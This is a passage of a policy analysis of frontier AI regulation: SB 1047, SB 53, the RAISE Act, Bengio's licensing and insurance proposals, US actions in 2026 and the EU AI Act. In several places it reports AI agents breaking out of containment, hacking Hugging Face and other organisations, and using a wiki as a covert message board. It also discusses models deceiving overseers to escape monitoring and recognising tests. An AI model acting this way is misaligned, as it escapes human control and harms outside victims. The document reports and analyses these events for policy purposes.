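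The bill might also have imposed duties on open models for longer. It required yearly statements of compliance for as long as a model remained in public use. A company could end this requirement for a hosted model by withdrawing it, but a published model may remain in use indefinitely.

These drawbacks are real but much smaller than the ones LeCun described. Start-ups depend on models that larger companies publish, so they would have suffered if those companies had stopped. But the bill exempted every model that cost less than $100 million to train. At worst, start-ups would have lost free access to some of the newest and most expensive models, and only if the developers judged them too dangerous or too legally risky to publish.

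### Who else took sides

Current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta supported the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. They said it was feasible to test whether a powerful model could cause severe harm. So at least some people who had worked at Meta disagreed with LeCun, its chief scientist. Elon Musk also supported the bill.

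Anthropic changed its position. Goldman (2024) reports in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that the bill came too early. The company then asked Wiener to focus the bill on developers whose poor safety plans had contributed to a catastrophe, and after the August amendments it said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

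OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Andrew Ng, and the Democratic congresswomen Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren. OpenAI wanted the federal government to handle serious risks. The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta had launched to promote open AI, said that the bill put undue burdens on open-source development and would make people more dependent on proprietary systems. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face supported the aim of making developers more accountable, but warned that the bill could also cover models built by public bodies, charities or groups of researchers.

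LeCun often warns that large companies use regulation to protect themselves from competition. SB 1047 fits that pattern badly, because OpenAI and Google opposed it, even though they sell access to closed models and had reason to welcome a law that crippled their open rivals. They would also have had to pay for the bill's audits and tests, so their opposition doesn't prove that it would not have harmed open models, but it does suggest that they did not expect to profit much from it.

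### Why Newsom vetoed it

The Assembly passed the final version 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate passed it 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom then had until the end of September to decide.

Newsom objected mainly to which models the bill covered. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions. He wanted a law based more firmly on evidence about how AI was developing.

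LeCun got the veto he wanted, but mostly for reasons other than his own. He would agree with Newsom's complaint that the bill ignored the settings in which AI is used, which is close to his view that the law should govern uses. On other points Newsom sounded more like Bengio. He rejected the idea that there was no problem to solve and wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". His message does not mention open source, which was LeCun's main concern. If smaller models can be as dangerous as large ones, a better law would cover more models than SB 1047 did, including many open ones, and LeCun would have liked that even less.

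In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener said that Newsom had criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Newsom had a point about smaller models, because no agency could have extended the bill to a dangerous model that cost $50 million. But a year later Newsom signed another law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations, perhaps because he found the threshold more acceptable in a law that required much less of developers.

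### What survived in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations, which Wiener used to write Senate Bill 53. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The new law is mainly about transparency (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers gave up provisions on safety and liability after lobbying by the technology industry.

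| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Over 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning by the developer |
| Main duties fall on | Any developer of such a model | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Must meet the duty of reasonable care | Developer must publish and follow it, but largely sets its own standard |
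| Release | Barred if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report |
| Shutdown | Required for copies the developer controls | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the computing cost, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation |

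SB 1047 and SB 53 both protect employees who report dangers and plan a public computing centre for researchers. SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because a large developer can be fined for failing to publish its safety plan or report an incident even if nobody is hurt. But a company with a weak plan can comply by following it.

New York similarly scaled back its RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53, though it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has since passed a law as well, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety plans and incident reporting.

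Bengio and Hinton supported the RAISE Act in 2025. SB 53, however, falls below the minimum in Bengio's 2024 letter, because it doesn't require developers to make their models reasonably safe. LeCun appears to have said little in public about either law, which would be consistent with his 2023 Senate testimony, where he spoke favorably of transparency rules.

### Has open release suffered?

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and there is little sign that it has reduced open release. It requires developers to publish a report when they release weights, but many already did so voluntarily. Thinking Machines Lab did more testing on its Inkling models than the law requires. Meta has become more reluctant to publish weights, but it signalled this in July 2025, two months before Newsom signed SB 53. The RAISE Act is not yet in force, so it cannot have had much effect.

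SB 53 shows that a law can place duties on frontier developers without noticeably harming open models, which counts against any claim that all frontier regulation threatens open models. But it doesn't fairly test LeCun's prediction about SB 1047, because it left out that bill's ban on dangerous releases, its audits and its liability for damages.

SB 53 also did not cover the kind of incident that Bengio feared. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the state decided the breach was not serious enough to require a report from OpenAI. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. They must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

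SB 1047 had a broader definition, which included any case where a model did something no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach within 72 hours, though its lawyers could have argued that an attack on a company that hosts AI models did not make a $500 million disaster more likely. The shutdown rule would have added little, because OpenAI was able to stop its agents once it understood what they were doing. An outside audit might have helped more if it had found the weak monitoring beforehand.

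Newsom is now reconsidering some of what he vetoed. On September 18, 2026, he ordered state agencies to make recommendations on kill switches, compulsory independent checks and wider incident reporting, as Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. California has also created a scheme for approved auditors, but developers don't have to use them. In December, the state's attorney general and a state senator proposed going well beyond SB 1047 with "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

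## What does Bengio want governments to do?

SB 1047 was the least Bengio would accept, and he had asked for much more before Wiener introduced it. On July 25, 2023, he testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he named four things governments could influence: who has access to powerful AI, whether it acts as people intend, how capable it is, and how much it can affect the world. Most of his later proposals restrict at least one of them.

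### Licences for training and release

In the testimony, Bengio compared powerful AI to passenger jets, which very few people may fly. He proposed that companies and individuals should need a licence to work with highly capable systems. Developers would register any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, and document their safety work before training and before and after deployment. He also wanted strict rules or bans on highly advanced AI built with methods that risk unintended goals, such as reinforcement learning, until there was clear evidence of safety. Every leading developer now uses reinforcement learning, so such a ban could apply to most frontier models.

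That December, Bengio asked senators to treat a potentially dangerous system like a new drug, which counts as unsafe until the manufacturer proves otherwise (*Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023). The regulator would also be able to switch the system off. The burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive, because the developer can then go ahead only if the burden is on the government to prove danger.

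Bengio told the UN Security Council on September 23, 2026 that governments should license frontier AI as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and that developers must show independent experts that a system is "safe to train and safe to deploy" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). This proposal rests on his premise that no known method reliably controls an agent's goals. He also said that month that if AI kept improving and nobody solved this problem, it was "almost certain" that some systems would be smart enough to get through people's defences (*Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum*, 2026).

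But a developer may be unable to prove that a rare danger is rare enough. Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of doing something dangerous on each task. To show with 95% confidence that $p$ is below some limit, the developer needs $n$ tests without a single failure, where

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{or roughly} \quad n \ge \frac{3}{p}$$

Checking a limit of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 tests, and checking one in a million takes about 3 million. GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts on the British institute's network cost about $168 each. At that price, 3,000 tests would cost about $500,000 and 3 million would cost about $500 million. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, so no number of tests is enough if it can recognise a test.

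Bengio hopes that research like LawZero's will eventually replace some of this testing with proof. Until then, a strict licence would in effect be a moratorium on the most capable agents. In 2023 he asked only for evidence that a system was "sufficiently safe", which is more workable, but somebody still has to decide what counts as sufficient.

### Would licences protect the largest companies?

Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year in tests, audits and legal advice. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, but 40% for one with $50 million. Bengio anticipated part of this problem. In his July testimony he proposed that a substantial share of licensed organisations have a duty to spread the benefits of AI, and in December he suggested that governments fund non-profit laboratories in several democracies. These measures would stop a few companies from controlling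 all powerful AI, but they wouldn't make a licence cheaper for a start-up.

LeCun thinks the whole purpose of such rules is to protect large companies. On November 22, 2026, he reposted a video from the 2023 hearing at which Bengio had asked for licences. In it, Amodei tells Congress that a developer loses all control of a model once it releases the weights. LeCun accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers for seven years to get open models outlawed, according to 凤凰网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人：中世纪邪教* (2026), a Chinese news report.

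LeCun has some evidence for his charge of exaggeration. In 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then a research executive, at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous. Cornell researchers later rated the credibility of its text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for a smaller version. But a false alarm in 2019 is weak evidence about models that can break into hardened networks. The accusation also fits Bengio less well than Amodei, because Bengio doesn't sell a closed model. He does have an interest in public funding for safe AI, since LawZero depends on it. In an October essay for the news site Transformer, Bengio (2026) wrote that LawZero had a plan to secure "billions more".

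### What he would do about open weights

In his two Senate statements, Bengio proposed restrictions on powerful models, not a ban on all open weights. In July 2023 he proposed that only licensed organisations should have access to trained models "beyond a critical threshold of competency". In December he added that a regulator, not a company's chief executive, should decide whether a developer could release a powerful frontier model openly. Together, these proposals would have a regulator apply a capability limit before release. Developers could still publish weaker models, but the limit could amount to a ban on openly releasing the strongest ones, which LeCun most wants to see published.

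Bengio also wrote in his December statement that governments need to know where the most advanced models are, just as they know where uranium is. This matters for the rest of his programme, because nobody can keep a register of the copies once a developer publishes a model's weights. A compute threshold also stops working. If training a dangerous model from scratch takes $10^{26}$ operations but adapting a published one takes $10^{23}$, the adaptation uses a thousandth of the computation and never comes to the regulator's attention.

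Bengio did not say in either statement where the capability limit should lie, which leaves the hardest decision to the regulator. SB 1047, which he supported in 2024, would have let developers make the first judgement, which the state could then challenge in court. He has since focused more on what AI agents do inside companies. He did not mention open weights in his Security Council speech, and at the UN forum that month he warned that rules on releasing models would not be enough to make AI safe.

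### Liability and compulsory insurance

Bengio supports liability because he thinks developers do not bear the full cost of the harm they may cause. In 2023 he mentioned liability as one of several incentives, and under SB 1047 careless developers would have paid damages. He went further at the Security Council, saying that "liability insurance should be required".

Insurance replaces a possible future loss with a yearly premium. Suppose the law requires each developer to hold $10 billion of cover. An insurer estimates the yearly chance of a claim for the full amount at 1% for a developer with insecure sandboxes and 0.2% for one with secure sandboxes, so the expected claims are $100 million and $20 million a year. The insurer adds 25% for its costs and profit, which brings the premiums to $125 million and $25 million. If secure sandboxes cost $40 million a year, the first developer would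 save $60 million a year by switching to them.

Liability alone might not have this effect. If the careless developer is worth only $2 billion, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.2% saves it $16 million a year, so it would not spend the $40 million. An insurer also has reason to inspect the sandboxes before selling a policy, because it pays for the harm caused by any flaws its inspectors miss.

This works only up to the limit of the cover. If $p$ is the yearly chance of a loss $L$, $K$ is the most the insurer will pay, and $m$ is its margin, then

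$$\text{premium} = (1+m) \times p \times \min(L, K)$$

Suppose the developer's models also carry a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that would cost $5 trillion. The expected cost to society is $5 billion a year. But the insurer would pay at most $10 billion, so the catastrophe adds only $12.5 million to the premium. A safety measure that halved the risk would be worth $2.5 billion a year to society but would save the developer only about $6 million.

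Legislators can't solve this by requiring $5 trillion of cover, because no insurer could pay such a claim. Insurance also couldn't compensate anyone for human extinction, the outcome Bengio fears most. The nuclear industry, one of the industries Bengio takes as a model, also faces possible claims too large to insure. American law has required reactor operators to carry insurance since 1957, but it also caps what the industry must pay after an accident. Reactor safety depends mostly on licences and inspections.

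Smaller risks are hard to price too, because insurers have records of only a few AI breaches, most of them from 2026, compared with millions of car accidents. If one insurer estimates the chance of a claim at 0.01% and another at 1%, their prices will differ by a factor of a hundred, and developers will buy from the one with the lower estimate. There are no records of AI catastrophes, so any premium for one would be largely a guess. Compulsory insurance therefore suits damage on the scale of the Hugging Face breach much better than the disasters that first led Bengio to ask for regulation.

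### Independent verification

Bengio also wants somebody other than the developer to check that a model is safe. In April 2025 he, Hinton, Russell and others signed a letter, published by the policy group Fathom (2025), supporting the Californian bill SB 813. Under the bill, the state's attorney general would accredit private bodies of independent experts and leaders from civil society and industry. These bodies would write safety standards and assess developers against them. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would receive some protection under state law.

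The signatories argued that AI changes too quickly and unpredictably for traditional government agencies to regulate it easily. A private body could update its tests every few months, while a legislature might take years. This is one of the few arguments for oversight that starts from a premise close to LeCun's, since he also thinks that early rules may be wrong for later systems.

The main objection is that companies could capture the bodies that check them. If developers choose and pay their assessors, a strict assessor may lose customers. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products and many of the ratings proved far too high. A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning the assessor and setting the fee, but it could do little about a careless developer that stayed out of a voluntary scheme.

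SB 813 is also in tension with Bengio's views on liability. If an approved model still did damage, the victims might have to bear part of the cost because of the bill's legal protection. The letter therefore looks more like support for a bill that might pass than a change of mind. The signatories wrote that many of them thought more had to be done but might disagree about what. In 2026 Bengio was asking for compulsory licences and insurance.

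### Oversight inside companies

In October 2025, Bengio and Charlotte Stix, a researcher in AI governance, published *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* in TIME. They called companies' internal and often private AI development a serious threat to society. Nine months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

A law that applies only at release can leave a model unchecked for months. Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, uses it internally to write code and run experiments, and releases it in June. For five months, nobody outside the company checks what may be the most capable model in the world. To prevent this, Bengio wants governments to require evidence of safety before training as well as before deployment, and to make developers monitor and report all security incidents. He wants evidence before training because he thinks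 training itself can produce goals nobody chose.

Inspectors would have to rely on the company's own records. The outsiders who investigated OpenAI's agents had only six days to go through those records. A permanent inspector would do better, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every nuclear power plant. But an AI company may train a new version of its model every few weeks, much faster than a reactor changes. Giving more people access to unreleased models would also make theft more likely.

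### International control

Since 2023 Bengio has called for a treaty and a UN agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He suggested that countries that signed might exclude others from the AI supply chain, which would make it hard for those others to buy advanced chips. He argues that one country can't protect itself alone, because a released model or an escaped agent can cross any border.

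Bengio's proposals of autumn 2026 range from a shared register of accidents to a worldwide prohibition. On September 21, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN panel of 40 experts that he co-chairs, published its assessment of the Hugging Face breach. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) found that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could reliably control more capable agents, and suggested adapting the incident reporting and independent scrutiny used in aviation and medicine. On September 23, Bengio urged the Security Council to agree that nobody, whether a company or a government, may build AI capable of large-scale harm. On October 13, he joined more than 400 scientists in calling for an international body to standardise containment and record every containment failure, according to Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton,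 Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.

The register would be much easier to achieve than the prohibition. Countries that distrust each other already share reports on air accidents, and a register is useful even if some stay out. A prohibition works only if each government believes that the others are obeying it. Inspectors could find large data centres but would struggle to tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one. Their job would get harder as developers learned to build the same model with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, a hidden project would need only an eighth as much after three years.

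The governments that matter most do not agree on the aim either. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the September session as the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The United States used the session to reject international controls, while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Bengio has acknowledged the precedent of 1946, when the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control. The plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the arms race first.

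### The calls for a slowdown

Some of the companies that Bengio wants to regulate began asking for restraint in September 2026. A few days after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. According to Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026), he warned that swarms of agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Isaac's *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (2026) quotes his argument that developers should pace improvements "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Amodei also wanted independent auditors and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him about the pace. More than 1,000 AI workers petitioned the US government for regulation, according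 to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

Bengio welcomed the companies' stated wish to slow down but rejected their claim that they can't. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said at the Security Council, adding that nobody should count on them to do so. The table shows why both he and the companies may have a point. Its numbers are invented, and each is the value of an outcome to one company.

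| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

Each company gets 1 more by racing than by slowing down, whatever its rival does. So both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down. Each company is free to stop, as Bengio says, but it would be worse off if it stopped alone. If a government imposed a penalty of 2 on racing, both companies would do better to slow down. The penalty would not deter a rival in a country that did not impose it, so Bengio's national measures need an international one as well.

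In Seoul on October 12, LeCun rejected the calls for a slowdown. According to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he said that an AI takeover was science fiction, that present systems were not smart enough to control humanity, and that progress would be gradual. The Chosun Daily reported that he also considered such calls contrary to the Enlightenment. In November he similarly called Amodei's warnings a "new medieval obscurantism".

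The comparison is strongest against a rule that would permanently keep knowledge from the public. Amodei was asking for slower progress, not less public knowledge, and pharmaceutical companies test medicines before selling them without violating Enlightenment principles. LeCun's practical claims in Seoul also help his opponents. He said that developing AI would be safer than building jets if people set proper safety standards, which comes close to arguing for such standards. He added that developers could fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, although he has long argued that fine-tuning leaves too many questions uncovered.

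By October Bengio was less hopeful about government action. In 2023 he had asked legislators to act before a crisis, but in his Transformer essay he wrote that he did not think governments would regulate enough in time, and he asked employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies.

### What the United States did in 2026

In June 2026, the US government used a power much like licensing without passing a law to create it. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to block foreigners' access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both models until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats this as part of a de facto licensing system, although a presidential order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

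In *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, Kitson (2026) reports that LeCun called the block fundamentally wrong and compared it to banning the printing press. The licensing Bengio wants would differ from the block in that developers would present evidence to independent experts under rules that apply to everyone. He worries about concentrated power as well as unsafe models. An official who can stop one company's product for 19 days without a published safety standard could use the same power to punish a critic or help a competitor.

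Members of Congress have since proposed more formal systems. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act, none of which had become law by December 4. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could test frontier models and block dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act is furthest from Bengio's programme because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

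| Instrument | Bengio's proposal | Closest American measure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Proof of safety before training and before deployment (2023, 2026) | MONITOR Act: approval before the release of an advanced model |
| Liability | Damages for harm, backed by compulsory insurance (2026) | SAFE AI Act: developers liable for their models' unintended acts against outsiders |
| Internal oversight | Independent checks on unreleased models (2023, 2026) | SAFE AI Act: government evaluators inside companies |
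| Slower development | Support for a slowdown (2026) | SAFE AI Act: power to limit how fast capabilities grow |
| International control | Treaty, UN agency and shared incident reports (2023, 2026) | None; the government rejected international controls |

The SAFE AI draft comes closest to what Bengio wants, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. If METR's October estimate of the doubling time holds, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about 19-fold while the regulator prepared.

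Other proposals are either gentler or much stricter than Bengio's. In December, *돈 쏟아부은 투자자도, 개발사 CEO도 "브레이크 밟자"…AI 열풍에 제동 걸리나* (진, 2026) described a 14-day "waiting period" proposed by Amodei, and a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders for a law that would halt AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Z.ai waited at least two weeks before it published GLM-5.3. Bengio has joined a public call for a ban on developing superintelligence, but a general halt would go beyond his programme, and it might stop LawZero from building the safer system he hopes will replace today's agents.

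## How did the split play out in the EU's rules?

The European Union already has binding rules like those in the American bills. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates both some uses of AI, as LeCun prefers, and the development of general-purpose models, as Bengio prefers.

### Duties that grow with the model

The duties for general-purpose models apply to any company that offers one in the EU, wherever the company is based. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language, images or video.

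The European Commission's *Article 53* lists developers' basic duties. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share them.

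The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission explains as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the time, or from others with an equivalent impact. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Its developer must then test the model (including by attacking it), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

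A common estimate of training computation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. Suppose a start-up publishes a model with 20 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, under a fully open licence. The training took about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations, so the start-up needs only the copyright policy and the summary of its data.

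The start-up's next model has 400 billion parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the scale of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Training it takes $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, so the start-up now has the full set of duties, even though the licence is the same. It is still allowed to publish the weights. SB 1047 would not have covered this model, because California's threshold was ten times as high as the EU's.

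Training computation is a rough guide to danger. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model from December 2024, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, a third of the threshold, yet the model competed with leading closed models of its time. Newsom raised the same problem with computation in his veto, and the Act partly addresses it by letting the Commission place a model in the higher class based on its capabilities, regardless of how much computation its training used. A developer above the threshold can also try to show that its model is harmless, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission is reviewing the threshold, according to its *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

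### The dispute of 2023

These duties were nearly removed from the Act. The Commission's first draft, from 2021, mostly regulated uses of AI. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added duties on foundation models, an older name for general-purpose models.

On June 30, 2023, LeCun and executives of European companies signed a letter protesting the Parliament's draft, the Lincoln Daily News reported. The *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* said that the draft would heavily regulate foundation models "regardless of their use cases" and endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty.

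Bengio wanted more regulation than the Parliament did. In October he, Hinton and other researchers published a joint statement warning that people might irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI, as The Next Web's *‘We may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI,’ warn top academics* (2023) reports. They wanted regulators to check before deployment whether advanced systems could copy themselves, break into computers or help people make pandemic pathogens. VentureBeat's *AI godfathers Bengio and Hinton* adds that they asked governments to hold developers liable for foreseeable and preventable harm, and to be ready to license or pause some development.

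In November, France, Germany and Italy sided with LeCun's view. In a joint paper, they proposed codes of conduct for foundation models, without penalties at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). They argued that the "inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems" and not in the technology, as quoted in TechInformed's *France, Germany, and Italy reach agreement on AI regulation*. LeCun and Ng argue for the same distinction.

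The three governments presumably also wanted to protect two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act*. Euronews (2023) reported that an open letter to the three leaders objected to letting companies regulate themselves.

That December, negotiators settled the main dispute by agreeing to regulate models, which the three governments had opposed. The law kept the codes those governments wanted, but only as a way for developers to show that they were meeting legal duties enforced by fines.

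### What Bengio helped to write

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, provides that detail. Independent experts led the four working groups that drafted it. Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk, and others chaired the groups on risk assessment and governance.

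Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer that signs must write a safety framework, examine each model for four named dangers (weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control), and send the Commission's AI Office a report before release. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it or hold the model back. In many cases, the developer must also let independent evaluators test the model.

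The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its list of possible causes includes deception, self-replication, power-seeking and a model's resistance to having its goals changed. This is very close to the argument Russell made to LeCun in 2019, which Bengio later adopted.

The Code is more balanced on open weights. It does not forbid publication, but it calls for safeguards that suit the developer's release plans and can withstand attempts to remove them, including by fine-tuning. That standard is hard to meet for a model like GLM-5.3, whose safeguards would be easy to remove. One suggested safeguard is to keep the weights private at first and widen access in stages.

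Another clause follows LeCun's reasoning about marginal risk. Developers must protect unpublished weights from theft unless a more capable model is already publicly available to download.

The chapter's main weakness is that each developer sets its own standard for acceptable risk. Bengio has said that companies should not grade their own homework, but the chapter partly lets them. In November 2026, three policy groups, joined by Stuart Russell and others, complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

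### Why Meta refused to sign

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the roughly two dozen companies that had signed by August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. None of the large Chinese developers was on that first list.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote on LinkedIn that July that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". He said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers, went far beyond the Act, and would slow frontier model development in Europe and hurt companies that wanted to build on those models. LeCun was still Meta's chief AI scientist, but he appears to have left the public explanation to Kaplan.

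Kaplan was partly right that the Code went further than the Act. Article 55, for instance, requires developers to evaluate their models but does not mention outside evaluators. His complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because refusing to sign creates uncertainty too. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the law and persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects developers either to sign or to comply with all three chapters of the Code in another way.

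Mistral, which also publishes weights, signed the Code even though its chief executive joined a call that same month to pause parts of the Act for two years. So at least one developer of open models thought it could operate under the Code, which counts against the idea that such duties rule out open release.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, it can now demand information, test models, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore proportionally much heavier for small developers. A company with a turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to €600 million, or 3% of turnover, while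 one with a turnover of €50 million can be fined up to €15 million, or 30%.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that she wanted to know how developers keep people or AI from stealing a model. The questions also covered outside evaluators' access to models and how companies monitor use, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright.

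OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests after their agents hacked outside organisations, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The questions cover every case in which a model broke out of containment, any effects in the EU, and what the companies have changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

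In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall" such models. By early December the Commission had apparently done none of these things and fined nobody. It also has few people for the work. Before its new powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

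OpenAI has already filed an incident report with the Commission under the Act, Cornelißen writes, after its agents used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. California decided that its own law did not require a report even for the breach of Hugging Face. But the Act requires reports "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident in Graz for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. The Commission would not say when it received the report.

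### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during a test?

Whether the EU AI Act covers the testing of unreleased models is disputed, and the answer matters a great deal for the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exclusion puts testing outside the Commission's authority.

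But *Article 55*, in RGPD's copy of the legal text, requires developers of the most powerful models to deal with risks from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. Suppose a company tests a new model in June, and the model's agents break into a hospital's network in Vienna. The company starts selling the model in Europe in September. If the exclusion is broad, the Act never applied to the June test because it was research. If it is narrow, the company must show from September onwards how it prevents such escapes, and the Commission can ask what happened in June.

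The narrow reading seems more sensible, since the word "development" would otherwise add very little. Even under that reading, the Act probably still would not apply if the company never offered the model in Europe, even though the damage was in Vienna. Bengio wants regulators to examine a system before its developer trains it, and the Act falls well short of that. LeCun wants the law to leave research alone, and the exclusion gives him much of what he asked for.

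### Mistral and the Chinese developers

In October 2026 Mistral published Large 4, which it presented as the strongest open-weight model from outside China. If its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, Mistral has the same safety duties as OpenAI. Z.ai and other Chinese companies also have these duties when they offer a model above that threshold in Europe. A foreign developer of a fully open model below the threshold does not need a representative in the EU, according to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*.

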